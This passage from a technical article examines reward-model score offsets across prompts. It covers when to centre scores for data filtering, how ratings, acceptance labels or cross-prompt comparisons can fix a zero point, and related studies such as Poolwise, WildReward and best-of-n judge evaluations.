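If prompt offsets were only noise, subtracting an estimate of them should improve the selection. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this with Poolwise, their protocol for evaluating reward models on pooled data. Poolwise keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring responses, measures their average quality by an outside standard such as human ratings, and reports accuracy within prompts separately.

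The main test used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which one annotator rated each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4. Each prompt had four responses, giving a pool of 1,512, and each reward model selected the 30% it scored highest, or 454 responses. Of the six reward models, which had 7 to 8 billion parameters, three were trained on pairwise preferences and three on ratings of single responses.

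The researchers then centred the scores. They sampled 12 reference responses to each prompt from two small language models and subtracted the average score of those references. This kept the order of the responses within every prompt, yet it lowered the average rating of the selection for all six reward models:

| Reward model | Trained on | Share of selection replaced | Average rating of responses added | Average rating of responses dropped | Change in selection's average |
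|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Pairs | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 | −0.33 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Pairs | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 | −0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Pairs | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 | −0.15 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Ratings | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Ratings | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 | −0.13 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 | −0.07 |

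The last column is the share replaced multiplied by the difference between the two average ratings. For the first model, 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33. The two largest drops came from models trained on pairs, so a prompt's average score can carry useful information even if the training loss did not constrain it.

The loss appeared at every selection size tested, from 10% to 70% of the pool. On IFEval, where a program checks whether responses follow instructions, centring lowered the share of selected responses that passed by 6 to 11 percentage points. On RoSE, a set of news summaries rated for how much key content they include, centring made five of the six selections worse, four of them clearly. Centring also worsened selections based on scores from two Claude models acting as judges.

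Centring can do harm even when the original scores are perfect, because it removes real differences in quality along with the offsets. Suppose a reward model matches human ratings exactly, scoring two answers to an easy question 4 and 3, and two answers to a hard question 2 and 1. If the reference responses average 3.5 on the easy question and 1 on the hard one, the centred scores are 0.5, −0.5, 1 and 0. The answer that people rated 2 now ranks first because it beats its question's reference average by the most, even though people rated both answers to the easy question higher.

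The real selections shifted in the same direction. After centring, 29 to 102 fewer of the 454 responses came from the third of prompts with the best-rated responses, and 28 to 91 more came from the third with the worst-rated. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tried subtracting a fraction of the reference average. They chose the fraction on half of the prompts and applied it to the other half, which gave 12 trials for the six models. The best fraction was 0 in 11 trials and 0.1 in the other.

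Selecting by the human ratings instead of raw scores would raise the average by 0.40 to 0.53 points, to 3.73. Most of this gap comes from keeping too many responses to some prompts and too few to others. Correcting this without changing the rankings within prompts could add 0.36 to 0.48 points. Perfect rankings within prompts would then add only 0.04 to 0.06. No reward model could close the whole gap, because a single annotator's ratings vary partly by chance.

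### How can an unidentified offset carry information?

An offset is unidentified if the loss doesn't determine it, but a trained network's offset need not be random. The network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so what it learns from comparing responses to one prompt also affects how it scores responses to others.

In the linear head from earlier, r(x, y) = u · g(x) + v · k(x, y) + b, same-prompt comparisons determine v but not u. Suppose one entry of k measures a response's accuracy from 0 to 1, and training gives it a weight of 4 because accurate responses tend to win. Two answers to an easy question with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 get 3.6 and 3.2 from this entry. Two answers to a hard question with accuracies of 0.5 and 0.2 get 2.0 and 0.8. The entry adds more to the scores of the easy question's answers because they are more accurate, although no labeler compared them with answers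 to the hard one.

The term u · g(x) could cancel or reverse this advantage without changing the loss. But if the hidden states are fixed, u stays at its initial value, just as the bias b does, and if that value is small, the advantage remains. In a real network the hidden states also change during training, so two networks with the same loss could have offsets that differ greatly in usefulness.

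Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much it helps to fix the offset by training reward models on ratings. Let e be a response's score minus its rating, and ē the average of e over all the responses to one prompt. The mean squared error for that prompt then splits into two parts:

mean of e² = mean of (e − ē)² + ē².

A prompt offset doesn't affect the first part, but it changes the second, because ē is the average score minus the average rating. If two responses are rated 4 and 3 but score 3 and 1, the errors are −1 and −2, and the two parts are 0.25 and 2.25. Adding 1.5 to both scores reduces the second part to 0 and leaves the first unchanged.

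The researchers trained one set of models with both parts, another with the average ratings shuffled among prompts, and a third with the second part left out. They used 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each, and five random seeds for every version. On 1,123 new prompts, the top 30% of responses had these average ratings:

| Average ratings in the loss | Selection, 1.7 billion parameters | Accuracy within prompts | Selection, 0.6 billion parameters | Accuracy within prompts |
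|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.35 | 75.3% | 3.30 | 73.4% |
| Shuffled | 3.23 | 74.7% | 3.18 | 73.7% |
| Left out | 3.23 | 76.1% | 3.20 | 74.2% |

Training on the correct averages gave the best selection for every seed at both sizes. The models without the second part were slightly more accurate within prompts, so a developer who chose by within-prompt accuracy would have picked a worse model for filtering.

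In a second experiment, the team trained on pairs of responses from HelpSteer2, a later dataset, and included Bradley-Terry models. At 1.7 billion parameters, the models trained on correct averages selected responses rated 0.18 points higher than those the Bradley-Terry models selected. When each model instead picked the best of four responses to every prompt, the difference was only 0.02 points, which could easily be chance. Much of the Bradley-Terry models' disadvantage therefore seems to come from comparing responses to different prompts.

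Models trained on these pairs without the average ratings give the most direct evidence that an unidentified offset can be useful. Their loss did not constrain the offsets, yet centring lowered the average rating of their selections from 3.18 to 3.02. If the prompts' average scores had been pure noise, removing them should have raised that rating.

### Predicting a prompt's average score

Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) show in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* that a prompt's average score is also partly predictable from the prompt alone. They took 4,000 prompts covering coding, mathematics, instruction following and general chat, and sampled 32 responses to each from five language models. Three Bradley-Terry reward models scored the responses. The team then fitted a linear model that predicts the average score from an embedding, a list of 1,024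 numbers that represents the prompt's text.

On new prompts, the predictions explained between 22% and 59% of the variance in average scores, depending on the language model and the reward model. They often explained less of the variance within a single category. For mathematics prompts, the predictions for one reward model were sometimes worse than guessing the category's mean.

The offsets therefore can't be completely random, but they can be predictable without being meaningful. For example, a reward model that gave every coding answer 10 extra points would have predictable averages. Hasanaliyev and colleagues offer two tentative explanations for their result. Reward models are trained on many prompts with few responses to each, which may lead a network to use one scale for all of them. Some responses, such as refusals, may also get low scores whatever the prompt, which would give different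 prompts something in common.

They used the predictions for routing, which means deciding which of several language models should answer a prompt before any of them has done so. Their router picks the model i with the highest value of

predicted average score of model i on prompt x − λ · cost of model i,

where λ sets how much reward is worth giving up to save computation. Every candidate answers the same prompt, so adding C(x) to all the true averages doesn't change which model is best. The scale still matters, because λ converts units of score into units of cost.

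The offset cancels when the router compares models, even if it can't be predicted. The team fits one ridge regression per language model, and a ridge regression's predictions are linear in the values it is trained to match. If all the regressions use the same training prompts and settings, adding an arbitrary C(x) to those values changes every model's prediction for a new prompt by the same amount. The router balanced reward and cost better than sending every prompt to one model, and did about as well as a more complex router called Zooter, but this doesn't show that scores are comparable across prompts.

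### When to subtract the offset and when to keep it

Some researchers treat prompt offsets as noise and subtract them before policy training, which leaves the best policy unchanged. When filtering a pool, subtracting them is right only if prompts' average scores differ mostly for reasons other than quality.

One way to judge this is to compare how much scores and human ratings vary between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate the share of variance that lies between prompts, which is about 0 if all prompts have the same average and 1 if all responses to a prompt score the same. On HelpSteer, the share was 0.26 for human ratings and between 0.45 and 0.65 for 18 released reward models and judges. Correcting for random noise in the ratings raises the human share to between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on how reliable the annotators were. On HelpSteer2, the human share was about zero, but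 the six main reward models had shares of 0.34 to 0.64.

The researchers also checked whether a model's average score for a prompt tracked the quality of the responses. For each prompt, they averaged the model's scores over half of the responses and the human ratings over the other half, so that no response counted in both. On HelpSteer, the two averages had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.31 across prompts, not far below the 0.38 between two halves of the human ratings. On HelpSteer2, both the correlation between model scores and human ratings and the correlation between two halves of the human ratings were close to zero.

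By this measure, the differences between prompts on HelpSteer2 are noise. Centring each score there by subtracting the score of the other response to the same prompt raised the correlation between scores and ratings over the whole pool for four of the six reward models. Similar centring on HelpSteer lowered it for all six. But the 30% of HelpSteer2 responses with the highest scores had a slightly lower average rating after centring, which may be partly because a single response is a noisy baseline.

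The useful information also depends on giving the reward model the right prompt. When the researchers replaced every HelpSteer prompt with one generic instruction, the scores still clustered by original prompt, but the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average rating fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. Both averages here use all four responses.

So raw scores make sense for filtering if quality differs between prompts and the aim is to keep the best responses overall. Developers who want to preserve the mix of topics should select within prompts or groups of similar prompts, because raw scores can favour some topics. Pairwise training doesn't guarantee that the offset is useful, but a few hundred ratings from the developers' own pool would show which method works better.

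Keeping responses that score above a fixed cut-off is riskier than keeping a fixed share of responses. For each of six reward models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a cut-off that kept 30% of responses on one half of the HelpSteer prompts. The cut-offs kept 26% to 35% on the other half, but five of the six kept 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2. Different language models wrote the HelpSteer2 responses, so some of the increase may reflect better responses. Among the kept responses, the share rated below 2 rose by less than five percentage points for four of the six models.

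It is not yet clear whether better selection leads to better language models. The researchers trained one copy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on preference data from the top 30% by raw score, and another copy on data from the top 30% by centred score. The two sets shared fewer than half of their examples. Both trained models won only 50% to 51% of comparisons with the starting model, and neither clearly beat the other. But the language models used as judges usually changed their answer when the two responses swapped places, so the test was too weak to show that the two selections are equally good for training.

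The selection results have limits too. The main test had only 378 prompts, and some reward models may have seen related data in training. The size of the loss from centring depended on which language models wrote the reference responses. HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 differ in their responses, annotators and rating procedure, so we can't tell which of these explains why their results differ.

### Agreement across prompts can hide poor choices within them

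Good comparisons across prompts don't guarantee good choices among responses to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference labels, but choosing the highest-scoring response to each prompt (best-of-n) achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have achieved.

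The overall correlation was so much higher because 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels lay between prompts. We can write it as a weighted sum of the correlation between prompt averages and the correlation within prompts:

√(0.74 × 0.81) · r_between + √(0.26 × 0.19) · r_within ≈ 0.77 · r_between + 0.22 · r_within.

Landesberg found a within-prompt correlation of 0.27, which contributes only about 0.06 to the overall correlation of 0.47. A judge with the same prompt averages but no ability to rank responses within a prompt would still have an overall correlation of about 0.41.

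Ties made GPT-5's choices between responses worse. It used only about 20 different scores, and two thirds of the pairs of responses to the same prompt tied. On a set of matched pairs, asking it to compare two responses directly raised the share of the possible improvement it achieved from 21% to 61%. But direct comparison did worse than separate scores in a stricter test with four responses per prompt and a fixed computing budget.

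Landesberg recalibrated the scores of five judges by fitting a rising curve from scores to labels. This raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left the quality of the choices almost unchanged, because a rising curve can't reverse a ranking.

The overall correlation can still be suitable for comparing whole systems over many prompts. But if the systems answer different prompts, the offsets no longer cancel and can change the ranking. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski gave five language models different mixes of prompts in 20 trials and ranked them by average score. The ranking differed from the one on the full set of prompts in 0 to 12 of the trials, depending on the reward model.

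## What would give a reward score an absolute meaning?

To fix a zero point, developers need data in which a constant added to the scores doesn't cancel. Several kinds of data could help, but they don't all fix the same thing:

| Extra information | Differences between prompt offsets | Global offset | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of single responses | Fixed | Fixed | Ratings are noisy, and raters differ in strictness |
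| "Acceptable or not" labels | Fixed | Fixed | Each label says little, and one prompt's labels don't settle another's offset |
| Comparisons with a reference response to the same prompt | Fixed only if the references are equally good | Fixed by giving the reference a score of 0 | At least one extra comparison per prompt |
| Comparisons between responses to different prompts | Fixed | Free | It is unclear what people should judge |
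| Gaps between two ratings for the same prompt | Free | Free | The same as for ratings |

### Ratings of single responses

Training on ratings with a squared-error loss fixes the zero point because the loss is lowest when each prompt's average score equals its average rating, as follows from the earlier split of the error into two parts. If the two averages are equal, adding C to every score for a prompt raises that prompt's average squared error by C².

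Ratings usually cost money, but *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) extracted them from ordinary conversations between people and chatbots. A language model classified the user's reply to each response as rejection, correction, positive engagement or satisfaction. The team numbered these levels from 1 to 4 and dropped the unclear cases, which left about 186,000 labelled responses.

Their reward model estimates three probabilities for each response, that its label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The score is

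R = 1 + P(label > 1) + P(label > 2) + P(label > 3).

Probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6, which is the model's expected label. The loss compares each probability with the actual label, so raising all three for every response to a prompt increases the loss unless the labels justify it.

To test whether the scores were comparable across prompts, Peng and colleagues took 948 held-out responses, some with positive feedback and some with negative, and measured how often a random positive example outscored a random negative one. WildReward did much better than reward models trained on preference pairs. But the test examples came from the same collection of conversations as WildReward's training data and were labelled in much the same way, which could explain part of its lead.

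The paper's other results don't depend on the zero point. WildReward had a calibration error of 2.76%, against 8.81% for ArmoRM, but this test used score gaps between two responses to the same prompt, where the offset cancels. The team also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight responses to each prompt. Its average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6 with WildReward as the scorer, and to 60.4 with ArmoRM.

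### A bounded scale with labelled regions

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) adds coarser labels to pairwise data. For each response, its reward model assigns a probability to every whole-number score from 1 to 9, using the probabilities that a language model gives those digits. Training maximises the probability that a score drawn for the chosen response is higher than one drawn for the rejected response.

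This loss doesn't fix a zero either. If the model puts all its probability on a 6 for the chosen response and a 4 for the rejected one, the loss is zero, as it would be for a 9 and a 7. The ends of the scale only limit how far both scores can shift. Even so, the 32-billion-parameter version generally scored good responses above 5 and bad ones below 5, perhaps because the language model had already learned what such ratings usually mean.

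The paper then labels responses as good, normal or bad, and trains the model to score good ones from 7 to 9, normal ones from 4 to 6 and bad ones from 1 to 3. Moving two good responses down to 6 and 4 now raises the loss, although their order is unchanged. The labels reduced the calibration error from 10.62% to 5.18%. The calibration test does depend on the offset, because it checks the predicted quality level of single responses.

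The labels had mixed effects on how accurately the model chose between responses. At 32 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 66.1% to 67.3% on a benchmark of answers that can be checked, but fell from 91.3% to 88.9% on RewardBench. The paper suggests that the labels were too coarse, since an AI model assigned most of them and people made only simple corrections.

### Ratings don't always fix a zero

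Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, use only the gap between two ratings. In one of their methods, the loss for a pair is

−log σ(βΔ) + (g − βΔ)² / (2V).

Here βΔ is the score difference implied by the policy, g is the rating gap, and V is the assumed variance of the noise in that gap. A small V gives the ratings more weight. Any prompt offset cancels in both terms.

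The rating gap helps to fix the size of score differences. If one response is far better than another, nearly everyone prefers it, so preference labels barely distinguish a score difference of 5 from one of 6 (the better response is preferred 99.3% of the time against 99.8%). A rating gap measures the difference directly. The known error bounds for methods that use only preferences grow exponentially with the range of true rewards. Viano and colleagues prove bounds without that exponential factor when the rating gaps are accurate enough.

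They motivate their work partly by pointing out that a preference doesn't show whether both responses are good or both are bad. But a rating gap doesn't show this either, because ratings of 5 and 4 have the same gap as ratings of 2 and 1.

Discarding the absolute level can still be an advantage. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study ratings whose average has the form f(x, y) + b(x), where the model can learn f but may be unable to represent b, which depends only on the prompt. Suppose a linear model predicts ratings from answer length alone. Two answers to one prompt have lengths 1 and 2 and ratings 1 and 0, while two answers to another have lengths 5 and 6 and ratings 9 and 8. The shorter answer is rated higher for both prompts, but the best straight line through all four points rises by 1.8 for each unit of length. A model trained on the ratings themselves would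 therefore pick the worse answer to both prompts, while one trained on differences within prompts would learn the correct slope of −1.

Differences contain little information, however, when responses to the same prompt are very similar. In a simulation with no prompt-only term and few informative pairs, Lee and colleagues found that training on absolute values worked better than training on differences. As they increased the prompt-only term, training on differences became the better method.

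They also trained simple scorers on 800 real prompts, using scores from three released reward models as ratings, and measured how far the chosen response fell short of the best one available. With 512 responses per prompt, training on differences reduced this shortfall by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% for the three reward models. This test measures choices within a prompt, which can be made without a zero point. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiment, by contrast, including each prompt's average rating in the loss improved selection across prompts.

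### Options that everyone can refuse

Economists have the same problem when they model which product people buy. Adding a constant to the value of every option changes nobody's choice, and SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure* calls this a location shift. Economists can measure each option's value relative to a base option, so the choice model in Stata needs only A − 1 intercepts for A options. Choosing a base is only a convention, but economists can also include an outside option, such as buying nothing, and set its value to zero. How often people buy nothing then shows how attractive the products are as a group.

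Labelers could likewise have the option of rejecting both responses. If rejection has a score of 0, its probability is

P(neither) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))).

Labelers reject both responses 9% of the time when the scores are 2 and 1, and 67% of the time when the scores are −1 and −2. In both cases, 73.1% of the labelers who choose a response choose the first. Under the formula, a labeler accepts a single response with probability σ(r(x, y)).

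A fixed reference response works similarly, but a score of 0 means "as good as the reference". Wang and colleagues used canned refusals as references for harmlessness. The wording of these refusals is the same on every prompt, but their value may differ. The value of rejecting both responses can vary too, because a user loses little by going without a limerick but more by going without tax advice. These methods give each prompt a meaningful zero, but scores are comparable across prompts only if zero represents the same value on each one.

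The reference should also be close in quality to the responses. The information a labeler's choice gives about the score difference is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the labeler prefers the response to the reference. This is 0.25 for an even choice and about 0.01 if the response wins 99% of the time, so one even comparison is as informative as about 25 of the lopsided ones.

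### Setting a zero with ten labels

Suppose a pairwise reward model scores ten answers to a tax question, and labelers accept four of them. We want to subtract a number t from the scores so that zero means an even chance of acceptance:

P(accept y) = σ(r(x, y) − t).

The most likely t is the one for which the ten probabilities sum to 4, the number of accepted answers. Here that is t = 6.74:

| Original score | Number of answers | Accepted | Score after the shift | Predicted chance of acceptance |
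|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 2.26 | 91% |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 0.26 | 56% |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | −1.74 | 15% |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | −3.74 | 2% |

The standard error of t is 1 / √(Σ p(1 − p)), or 0.87, so a rough 95% interval runs from 5.0 to 8.4. An answer that originally scored 7 could have anywhere from a 19% to an 88% chance of acceptance. With 100 labels in the same proportions, the standard error would fall to 0.27.

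The calculation also assumes that acceptance depends on the scores as steeply as preferences do. If labelers are less consistent when they judge single answers, we need to fit a slope as well, and ten labels are too few to estimate it accurately.

The labels also don't determine the zero point for any other prompt. If the same reward model scores two limericks 3 and 1, subtracting 6.74 gives −3.74 and −5.74, which predicts acceptance rates of 2% and 0.3%. But the model would fit the preference data equally well if it scored them 13 and 11, and the predicted rates would then be 99.8% and 98.6%.

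Ten labels for each of 10,000 prompts would make 100,000 labels. Fewer can be enough if a network learns to predict the offset from the prompt, but they have to cover many different prompts, because more labels for the tax question would mostly improve the estimate for that question.

### Comparing responses to different prompts

Comparing responses to different prompts can make scores comparable across prompts without any ratings. If comparisons already connect all the responses to each of 10,000 prompts, 9,999 well-placed comparisons between prompts would leave only the global offset undetermined.

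Sun and colleagues tested this kind of data in 2024, in the same experiments that compared classifiers with Bradley-Terry models. They used responses from six language models to prompts from two datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. The reward model that stood in for human labelers supplied 40,000 noisy preference labels, either for two responses to the same prompt or for two random prompt-response pairs. Reward models trained on the cross-prompt labels did better in best-of-500 sampling than those trained on same-prompt labels.

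Cross-prompt comparisons helped most when responses to the same prompt were similar. In one test, the team ranked ten responses to each prompt and used only the middle two for same-prompt comparisons. Reward models trained on these pairs often failed to improve on the language model's ordinary responses, whereas cross-prompt comparisons helped substantially. When the team used the best and worst of the ten instead, cross-prompt comparisons helped less but did no obvious harm.

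Sun and colleagues attribute this to label accuracy, since larger differences are easier to judge. If the standard deviations are 1 within prompts and 3 between them, as before, labelers with k = 1 would correctly judge 67% of same-prompt pairs and 84% of cross-prompt pairs.

But "right" here means agreeing with the reward model that supplied the labels. That model can compare a limerick with a tax answer because it gives each a number, and the new reward model learns whatever prompt offsets those numbers contain. Best-of-500 sampling doesn't test whether the offsets mean anything, because it only compares responses to the same prompt.

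A person asked which of two responses to different prompts is better would first have to decide what "better" means. It could mean better of its kind, more useful to the person who asked, or closer to perfect. A flawless limerick might beat a mediocre tax answer under the first reading but lose to it under the second. These two readings would produce different offsets, so the instructions to labelers would partly determine the scores.

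Comparing scores across prompts is easier to justify when the prompts are similar. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) notes that changing one word of a prompt without changing its meaning probably won't change which responses are helpful, so it makes sense to compare scores across the two versions. It also warns that such comparisons would help little if the reward function changes abruptly between prompts, which it might. Long chains of similar prompts could connect very different ones, but the errors would accumulate. If each link has a standard error of 0.5, a chain of 100 independent links has a standard error of 5.

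### Is the zero only a convention of the rating scheme?

Viano and colleagues describe ratings as noisier than preferences. Random noise averages out, but differences in strictness may not. Suppose one rater would give every response 1 point less than another would. If the strict rater handles all the tax answers and the lenient one all the limericks, the reward model learns to score limericks 1 point too high relative to tax answers. New ratings from the same two people, divided the same way, wouldn't reveal the error. If developers assign responses to the two raters at random, the difference in strictness no longer favours one kind of prompt, though it adds noise to the ratings within each prompt.

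Raters can also become more or less strict over time. If they become half a point stricter between January and June, responses to prompts added in June get lower scores than equally good responses to prompts added in January.

Developers can move the zero by choosing which labels to keep, even if nobody's opinion changes. If they discard half of the negative labels at random, the odds of a positive label double for every response, and a model that predicts the log odds learns scores that are log 2, or 0.69, higher. In a sample of 10,000 user messages, Peng and colleagues found no clear feedback in about 82%, negative feedback in 17% and positive feedback in 1%. WildReward's scores therefore describe only the responses whose feedback Peng and colleagues kept.

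User feedback also measures satisfaction, which can differ from quality. Some users complained when a chatbot correctly refused a harmful request. WildReward corrected about 572 such labels, a tiny share of the data. Without the corrections, its smaller model's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on test pairs where refusing was right, and rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on pairs where answering was right.

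The zero is therefore partly a convention, but it can still be useful. Zero degrees Celsius is also a convention, and thermometers in different cities can be compared because they all use it. Pairwise training on same-prompt comparisons has no such shared convention. Ratings supply one if raters apply the same standard to every prompt, which is more plausible with a larger pool of raters because individual habits matter less. For datasets of equal size, Peng and colleagues got better reward models when the feedback came from ten times as many users, although they measured this on choices between responses to the same prompt.

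Developers can check for drift in raters' standards by mixing some previously rated responses into each new batch. If each rating has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average change across 100 re-rated responses has a standard error of 0.14. A drop of 0.5 points would therefore mean that the raters have almost certainly become stricter, and adding 0.5 to the new ratings would put both batches on roughly the same scale. Developers can't use this check to find out whether the first raters were too strict or too lenient, because the first ratings define the scale.
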